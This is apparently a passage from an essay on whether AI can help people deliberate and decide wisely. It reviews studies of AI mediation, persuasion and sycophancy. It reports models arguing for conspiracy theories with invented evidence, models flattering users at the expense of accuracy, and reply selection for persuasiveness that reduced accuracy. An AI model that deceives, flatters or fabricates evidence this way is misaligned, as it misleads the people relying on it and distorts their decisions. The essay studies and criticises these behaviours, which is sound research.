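The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard for a democracy to include everyone, treat them equally and have them think carefully at the same time. An election achieves the first two, and a citizens' assembly achieves the last two. AI mediation might achieve all three, because a language model can read a thousand opinions, which a human mediator can't do.

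Tessler and colleagues think a statement that a thousand people can accept may be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflects what those people wrote. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could check the statement at every level.

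Such a system could easily lose the views of a thinly spread minority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents use wheelchairs and object to a plan for new bus stops, and each table has one of them. If every table's statement leaves out its one objection, a problem that affects a tenth of the residents will be missing from the later rounds. In a single reading of all the opinions, the objection would have appeared 100 times. The worry is realistic, because Enríquez and colleagues note that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views. One remedy would be to pass a list of unresolved objections up with each statement.

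### Seven minutes of questions before a discussion

AI can also help a group without taking part in its discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat for ten minutes, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Beforehand, everyone read some neutral facts and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

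- Some talked with a chatbot about their view and the main reason for it, what they knew and were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue.
- Others answered the same questions in writing, without AI.
- The rest watched an unrelated video.

The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and not persuade, praise or lecture. For example, it could ask how a policy would work in practice or mention one consideration on the other side. The questions cover intellectual humility and perspective seeking, two of the strategies that Johnson and colleagues associate with wisdom.

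Groups whose members had talked with the chatbot had better discussions (differences in standard deviations):

| Chatbot compared with | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Video | +0.31 | +0.38 |
| Written questions | +0.27 | +0.30 |

About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no effect. The written questions had no detectable effect on the discussions. The chatbot also made no detectable difference in groups whose members all started on the same side, but 88 such groups were too few to rule out a benefit of the usual size.

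This is one of the more encouraging results for AI and wisdom. The chatbot wasn't present during the discussion, so people had to do the reasoning themselves, and preparing with it worked better than preparing with the same questions without AI. But the discussion followed within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would prepare the same way for their next argument.

### What the discussion scores measure

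Li and colleagues measured quality with the Discourse Quality Index, a widely used scheme for scoring political debate. They adapted it slightly for online chat. Each relevant message gets a score on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0: ignores what others said | 1: responds to it |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives at least two complete justifications |
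| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups affected | 0: only negative | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for others' proposals | 0: only negative | 2: says something positive |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position | 2: looks for agreement on the issue at hand |

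A group's score is the average total for its messages, out of a maximum of about 15. The chatbot groups scored 0.23 points higher than the video groups, equivalent to about one message in four gaining a point. No single dimension clearly explained this difference, although the chatbot groups justified their views better than the groups with written questions.

Several of these dimensions resemble what raters look for in tests of wise reasoning, such as attention to other viewpoints and a search for compromise. But none of them measures whether people admit ignorance or whether what they say is true. Someone who gives two well-constructed arguments from false premises gets the top score for justification.

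Google's Gemma 4 scored the messages. The same model had asked the questions, so it might have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro score all the messages again, and the two models' scores for each group agreed closely, but Google makes both models. People also scored a sample of 108 messages. On the messages that both people and Gemma considered relevant, their total scores correlated at 0.70, but their scores for respect towards groups hardly correlated. The sample was large enough to show that Gemma's scores partly agree with people's, but too small to test whether people would also have rated the chatbot groups higher.

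After talking with the chatbot, participants reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than participants in the other two conditions did. Most differences of this kind disappeared after the discussion, perhaps because by then everyone had talked to someone who disagreed with them.

Those who answered the questions in writing rated their understanding of the policy about 0.2 standard deviations lower than everyone else did, probably because they had tried to explain how it worked and noticed that they couldn't. The chatbot asked about the same things but did not have this effect. It may have helped people fill in the gaps, but it had no access to outside information, so it may also have left them feeling that they understood more than they did. The written exercise may have worked better than the AI at helping people notice what they didn't know, which is one element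 of wisdom.

### Socratic dialogue on divisive subjects

*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford University, reports two experiments with 5,000 people on deliberation.io, an online platform for public discussion. An AI held a Socratic dialogue with some participants, asking them to spell out the arguments for their own position. In the first experiment, people with extreme views on gun regulation related to mental health became more moderate after this dialogue than those who instead reflected in writing, used an AI to manage their emotions, or used one to correct their grammar.

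The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

The dialogue seems to have worked because people considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. In the experiment with group discussions, by contrast, better justification was one of the clearer gains. Both findings could be right, since the tasks and measures were different.

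An extreme view is sometimes correct, so becoming more moderate doesn't always make people wiser. A dialogue that made everyone more moderate about slavery in 1850 would have moved many abolitionists in the wrong direction. The follow-up results are better evidence of whether people became wiser. After a month, the effects had lasted in only some cases, and they hardly spread to subjects people hadn't discussed with the AI. People who had learned to consider other perspectives should have become at least a little more open-minded about those subjects too.

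### A comparison with deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a method Fishkin developed, a representative group of citizens gives its opinions on a subject, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts who disagree with each other. The organisers then ask for the citizens' opinions again. The changes suggest what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject.

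*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls as a standard for AI. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic from the polls, and the rest talked about travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and energy.

About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On average, their opinions tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, unlike those of people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

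Unlike the polls, however, the AI conversations didn't bring people closer together. The spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose after the conversations, although the rise wasn't significantly larger than among people who had talked about travel. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose two people rate a proposal 3 and 7 out of 10, and consider two ways their ratings could change:

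| | First person | Second person | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| After a poll | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| After talking with an AI | 3.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 5 |

The average rises by one point in both cases, but only the poll brings them closer.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that someone talking to an AI never meets a person who disagrees with them. In a deliberative poll, a retired miner may hear from someone whose home has flooded twice, and each has to answer the other. If that exchange is what brings people together, a more balanced chatbot won't replace it.

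The polls are also an imperfect standard. Their organisers choose the experts and the reading material, and a group can deliberate well and still be wrong. Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and on these a chatbot might well influence people differently than other citizens would. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model could sometimes do better than a poll by supplying a fact the poll missed. It is therefore a moderately good sign if a model moves people in the same direction as a poll, and a model that often moved them the other way would deserve investigation.

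### Who would agree to take part

Most participants in these experiments were paid and had already agreed to join. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey that asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about joining online discussions in which either AI or people did tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts. About 47% were willing to take part if people did the task, and 40% if AI did it. Respondents also expected the discussions with AI to be worse. Of those who had rejected at least one discussion with AI, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

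The respondents only read descriptions of the systems, and trying one might change their minds. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which people on Stanford's deliberation platform rated automated moderation about as highly as human moderation. But these people had chosen to take part, so their ratings don't show what reluctant people would think.

Losing some participants matters most if they differ from those who stay. Suppose a city invites 100 people, half of them comfortable with AI and half wary of it, and 25 of the first group and 15 of the second accept. Overall, 40% accept, but almost two-thirds of the participants are comfortable with AI. That could distort the result if the subject is, for example, AI in schools. In the German study, people who saw greater risks in AI were likewise put off more. A city could offer a version with human moderators, or invite more people who are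 wary of AI.

### Whether public uses have changed a decision

In July 2025, Washington, D.C. became the first US city to use deliberation.io, in partnership with researchers at Stanford and MIT. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, partners in the US and Ghana have also used the platform to discuss subjects such as AI in education, human rights and government reform. The platform can question users about their views, show how opinions are distributed, choose the order of comments and combine contributions into policy proposals.

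There seems to be no published evidence that any of these discussions changed a decision. A government might follow the advice, ignore it, or use it to support a plan it had already made. Ackoff's account of managers who left reports unread suggests that the last two are common. A city could make a discussion's influence easier to judge by publishing the draft policy beforehand and later listing what it changed and why.

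Public deliberation without AI has changed important decisions. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys, after objections that the old rules were unfair. The new formula weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. The process took 20 years. AI could have shortened the collecting and summarising of opinions, but participants probably spent some of those years negotiating and building trust, which a faster summary would not replace.

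### Agreement, understanding and good decisions

A more basic objection to the Habermas Machine is that agreeing on a text is not the same as deliberating. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that it values agreement too highly, keeps participation private and limits people to supplying opinions and rating statements. He also points out that a language model generated the questions for discussion and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants therefore had no say in what they discussed, although choosing the question can be the most political part of a debate. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

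Tessler and colleagues have a reasonable reply on agreement. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, even if they don't believe it deeply. A statement can record both agreement and disagreement, which gives the group a clearer agenda for its next meeting. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. Agreement can also be useful in itself. If the girl's mother and grandmother both accept the plan for school days and weekends, they are more likely to make it work.

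But none of this shows that they understand each other. The mother could accept draft B because she is tired of quarrelling, without learning why her daughter is unhappy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a system that keeps people apart may do little to build trust or empathy. People may answer more honestly in private, but they can also answer strategically. If the aunt learns that the system gives extra weight to objections, she could exaggerate hers.

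The experiments give even less evidence about whether decisions improve. The system looks for a statement that people will endorse, and including an important fact can make a statement less popular. Suppose only the aunt knows that the girl is afraid of her mother's new partner. One draft mentions this and another leaves it out. The mother doesn't believe it and the grandmother wants to keep the peace, so both prefer the draft without it, which wins two to one. The aunt can object in the next round, and a revised draft may include the fact, but the same three people vote on that draft too. Community Notes has a similar weakness, because a true note that one side dislikes may never appear.

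A human mediator might make the same mistake, and so might the family on their own, if the aunt were too embarrassed to speak in front of the mother. The system would at least let her write it down privately. Which method brings out such facts most often is a question that researchers could test:

1. Give groups of three a decision to make, and give one member of each group an unwelcome fact that should change it.
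2. Randomly assign the groups to talk directly, to use a professional mediator, to use the Habermas Machine, or to talk directly after each member has spent seven minutes with a questioning chatbot.
3. Count how many groups in each condition reach the decision that the fact supports.
4. Ask each person to write down the others' reasons, and have the others mark the answers.

The third step would measure the decision and the fourth would measure understanding. If the groups with the Habermas Machine agreed most often but used the fact least often, the system would be helping people agree on the wrong thing.

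## Whether wise help can be told from persuasive help

A family may be just as pleased with its mediator after agreeing on the wrong plan as after agreeing on the right one. Likewise, a person may be just as pleased with bad advice as with good advice. Developers improve a tool by testing changes and keeping those that raise its score, so it gets better at whatever they measure. Wise advice often can't be checked against a known right answer, and the easiest thing to measure instead is whether people liked the advice or found it convincing.

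This substitute can mislead even when ground truth exists. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One adviser says 70% and another says 90%:

| | Adviser who says 70% | Adviser who says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The first adviser, who is honest, has the better (lower) expected score, but a reader who rewards confidence will pick the second, who is overconfident. Checking one forecast doesn't help much, because the event happens 70% of the time, and then the second adviser scores better. After 100 independent forecasts like this, the first adviser is about 98% likely to be ahead. The aunt of the 15-year-old who wants to leave home will probably make this decision only once, so she can't learn much about the advisers from her own result.

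### Conversations that change beliefs

Conversations with language models can correct false beliefs. Earlier experiments found that these conversations durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) then studied theories that are still developing, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*.

The same kind of conversation can also spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false. Except where the table says otherwise, the researchers allowed the models to lie. The figures show how far belief moved on a 100-point scale:

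| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

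In the first two experiments, people rated the AI that argued for the theory about as unbiased as the one that argued against it, and they thought it made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two would have picked the one that made people's beliefs less accurate.

Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory and said whether they would share it. Arguments against the theories changed what people were willing to share much more than arguments for them did, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

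The instruction to be accurate also helped a lot. It cut the share of clearly false claims in arguments for the theories from 23% to 6%, and the model sometimes argued against the theory because the facts contradicted it. GPT-5.2 mostly did this without being told to be accurate. Even when the researchers told it to promote the theories, it lowered belief in them by 14 points, so developers can evidently build models that resist being used to promote them.

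But accuracy alone isn't enough. In the first three experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 5 to 12 points. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out their context, as the adviser does when it gives the aunt five true reasons and omits the sixth.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest study of persuasion by AI found that models persuade best with facts, or what look like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. They gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points,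 against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

Instructions to use information led a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. From their results, the researchers estimated that an AI built to be as persuasive as possible would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

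The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade significantly more people. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims runs out of good ones. That would be somewhat reassuring, because a developer could remove false claims without making true arguments less convincing.

One of their methods closely resembles ordinary AI development. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open models they had trained for conversation, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody had asked for less accuracy, but it fell because replies were selected for predicted persuasiveness instead. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which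 says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

These models were instructed to persuade, and the participants were paid to take a survey. People may not sit through 25 claims about housing policy in their own time. But a model can also mislead people by agreeing with them, even without instructions to change their minds.

### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, or asking whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to say yes to either question, partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings.

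Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

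They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, people trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

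The comparison may overstate the effect of flattery, because the disapproving AI could have made people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one instead. In its experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

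Their three-week trial, with 1,364 people, did find some harm. People who regularly discussed personal matters with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale). They also felt better understood by the AI, but the two groups did not differ in intellectual humility.

Flattery seems to affect political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Their opinions changed mostly because of the one-sided facts the chatbots gave them, but they enjoyed the conversations mostly because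 of the validation. Developers might therefore be able to make a chatbot present both sides while keeping its warm tone.

### Flattering advice that still helps

Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

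The ordinary chatbot flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and, on tasks with correct answers, made people more accurate by 0.12. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart.

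Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the facts and allowed for the flattery. That is plausible for a single decision made after one conversation, but flattery may do more damage over many conversations. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into a false belief. The person suggests a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the person returns with a bolder version. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, which makes them unlikely to allow for it.

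### Whether people want to be flattered

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. People can apparently recognise objective advice and still choose an AI for other qualities.

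Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. They measured its accuracy on questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people discussed policy with it and rated it out of five:

| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Trust | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 82% | 3.73 | 3.76 |
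| None | 60% | 4.26 | 4.41 |

When instructed to agree even if that made it less accurate, the model got only 9% of the questions right under pressure, but people's ratings of it didn't differ significantly from their ratings of the ordinary version. The accurate version may have been rated lower because of its tone, since the instructions changed its tone as well as its honesty. If so, a more tactful version might be both accurate and popular.

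People don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Across 102 other models, the researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Competition may therefore keep flattery at about its present level. That would be better than the runaway flattery Cheng and colleagues fear, but the aunt would still have an adviser inclined to agree with her.

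### Misleading tools and misplaced trust

People can test for flattery, but Forethought is more worried about errors that nobody knows how to test for. Its *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers what will happen when AI does most of the work of developing tools like those in Forethought's design sketches. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly, and the hard part would be finding out whether they lead people towards the truth.

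The first main risk Forethought describes is epistemic misalignment, in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. It is most concerned about conceptual research. People are poor judges of whether an explanation of consciousness, for example, clarifies the subject or only feels satisfying. If developers reward explanations that people find helpful, they may get ones that are merely persuasive. Society might then make major decisions on a false basis, such as giving power to digital minds that aren't conscious or mistreating ones that are.

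Developers could pay people to judge more carefully, but this would become relatively expensive as AI made the rest of the work cheaper. They could have another AI judge instead, but they would need to know that its small errors shrink over successive rounds rather than compound.

The second risk is trust lock-in, in which people settle on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust and then find it hard to leave. People adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted, so an early, mediocre adviser could keep its lead over better ones. It could also promote itself. If the aunt asks her usual AI whether a rival gives better advice about families, the company that makes her AI has a commercial reason to want it to say no.

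Waiting for better tools wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because some tool will be first anyway. Forethought even suggests that people who worry about lock-in should try to build the first one. That makes sense if they can build a better tool, but the makers of a bad tool may also believe theirs is better.

### Questions that nobody knows how to check

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, makes a more general version of this argument. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. One such question is whether insects or simple learning programs deserve moral concern.

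A proof can end an argument in mathematics, but Dai thinks there may be no fixed number of rounds of debate that would resolve every philosophical question. He compares philosophy to a computer that can keep changing its answer. The computer may eventually settle on the right answer, but someone watching would never know whether its current answer was final.

This makes philosophical reasoning hard to train. Dai divides it into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. Developers might train a model to imitate how people evaluate arguments, then search for the arguments it rates highest. But there is little training data for proposing arguments, and the gradual changes happen inside people's heads, where nobody can record them. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that it's safe to leave these two out. The persuasion experiment somewhat supports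 this worry, since searching for the highest-rated reply made the claims less accurate.

One reader suggested building many different models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they kept agreeing with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that all of them might fail on a class of problems nobody had thought to test. Another reader objected that philosophy is good at asking questions and dividing them into pieces a science can answer, but was never good at answering them. If so, people should expect less from an AI philosopher, but they would still have to decide philosophical questions such as how to treat insects.

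Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and says that even AIs that didn't find them would probably get closer than humans. Even if this is true, it doesn't answer Dai's question of how anyone would know. People might have no good reason to believe an AI that was better at philosophy than any human, and they might completely believe a worse one.

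Most decisions aren't this hard. Much of the aunt's problem depends on facts she can look into about her niece's home. Dai's argument applies mainly to the part that remains when she knows all the facts.

### Scored forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest kind of advice to check. Forethought thinks AI could improve forecasting tools without serious difficulty in establishing ground truth, and that good tools would earn trust through their track records. Developers could also train models only on text from before a certain date and score the models' forecasts of later events, so they wouldn't have to wait years for a track record.

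This covers decisions that depend mostly on events that happen often and soon, such as how many beds a hospital will need next week. It doesn't cover rare or distant events very well, and it can't show how much an outcome matters. If an adviser is right about hospital beds hundreds of times, its users may also trust its view on which patients should get them, although its record is no evidence about that.

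### Tests of calibration and candour

Forethought also proposes public tests that would rank AI systems by qualities such as calibration, clarity and resistance to flattery. In a flip test, testers change one detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the advice changes. They might swap the names of two companies to see whether a model favours its own maker, or describe the same quarrel from each side.

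A flip test can reveal a model's errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Naveed and Fain gave their model two accounts of each of 1,591 conflicts, one from each side. With no special instructions, the model told both sides that they weren't at fault in 25% of the conflicts. In each of those conflicts, at least one verdict must have been wrong unless neither side was to blame. Instructions to put accuracy first lowered the figure only to 19%.

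The aunt could try this herself by describing the situation as she sees it, then starting a new conversation and describing it as the girl's mother would. If the replies warmly support both sides, she will have learned to ignore that support, but she still won't know where the girl should live.

Calibration tests cover questions with known answers, and flip tests also cover some conflicts of values. Neither detects an adviser that is consistently wrong. A model that always sided with parents would pass the flip test with the mother and the aunt, and a calibrated model could still leave out the most important fact. Developers might also train their models to pass the tests, so Forethought suggests varying them.

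Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require sycophancy audits before a model is released. These would reach people who never look at rankings, but an audit of single questions could miss a model that becomes more agreeable over weeks of conversation.

### Audit trails

An audit trail lets someone trace a claim back to its evidence. In Forethought's version, a reader could tap any claim to see its sources, how reliable each one is, and whether several copied the same original. Another tool would highlight misleading rhetoric, such as selective quotation. Forethought estimated in 2025 that highlighting an hour's reading would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, so it would make most sense for documents that are important or have many readers.

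Open records would also help with trust lock-in, because outsiders could examine how a tool works and settle disputes about whether it deserves trust. They help with decisions that rest on published evidence, such as whether a medicine is safe, but much less with private decisions, since nobody has published what happens in the girl's home. Tracing each claim to its source also doesn't reveal what the adviser left out.

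### Rival advisers

A second adviser could point out what the first one omitted. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, then had a second AI correct the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%.

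This is encouraging, but the participants knew which AI to distrust, and the second AI's task was always to correct the first. If two rival AIs each accused the other of lying, people might believe the one they heard last, or the one that agreed with them.

Rival advisers can help resolve a dispute that a decisive fact would settle, provided one of them knows the fact and has a reason to mention it. They are less useful if both learned the same mistake from similar training data. They can't be relied on to settle the kind of question that worries Dai, because each may always have another argument. The aunt might still benefit from hearing the best arguments for her niece's freedom and for her niece's safety, as long as she doesn't assume the more eloquent side is right.

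### Builders with other incentives

Forethought would like organisations that serve the public to build these tools, because a builder's motives influence thousands of small design choices. A builder that doesn't earn more when people keep chatting has less reason to flatter them, just as a company whose feed isn't funded by engagement has less reason to promote outrage. In principle, this remedy covers every kind of decision the tools help with, including private ones that leave no record.

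But a charity also needs users and may judge its adviser by how satisfied they are. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, that measure would have counted against the most accurate version. A public-spirited builder could also be sincerely wrong about how much a girl's independence matters, and would have no better way to find out than a company would.

Few organisations have both the right motives and enough money for the computing power to build their own AI tools. As a compromise, Forethought proposes that smaller organisations test other people's tools and publish the results, which costs less than building competing ones. The evaluators would need funding from outside the companies they test, and enough customers or regulators would have to act on the results.
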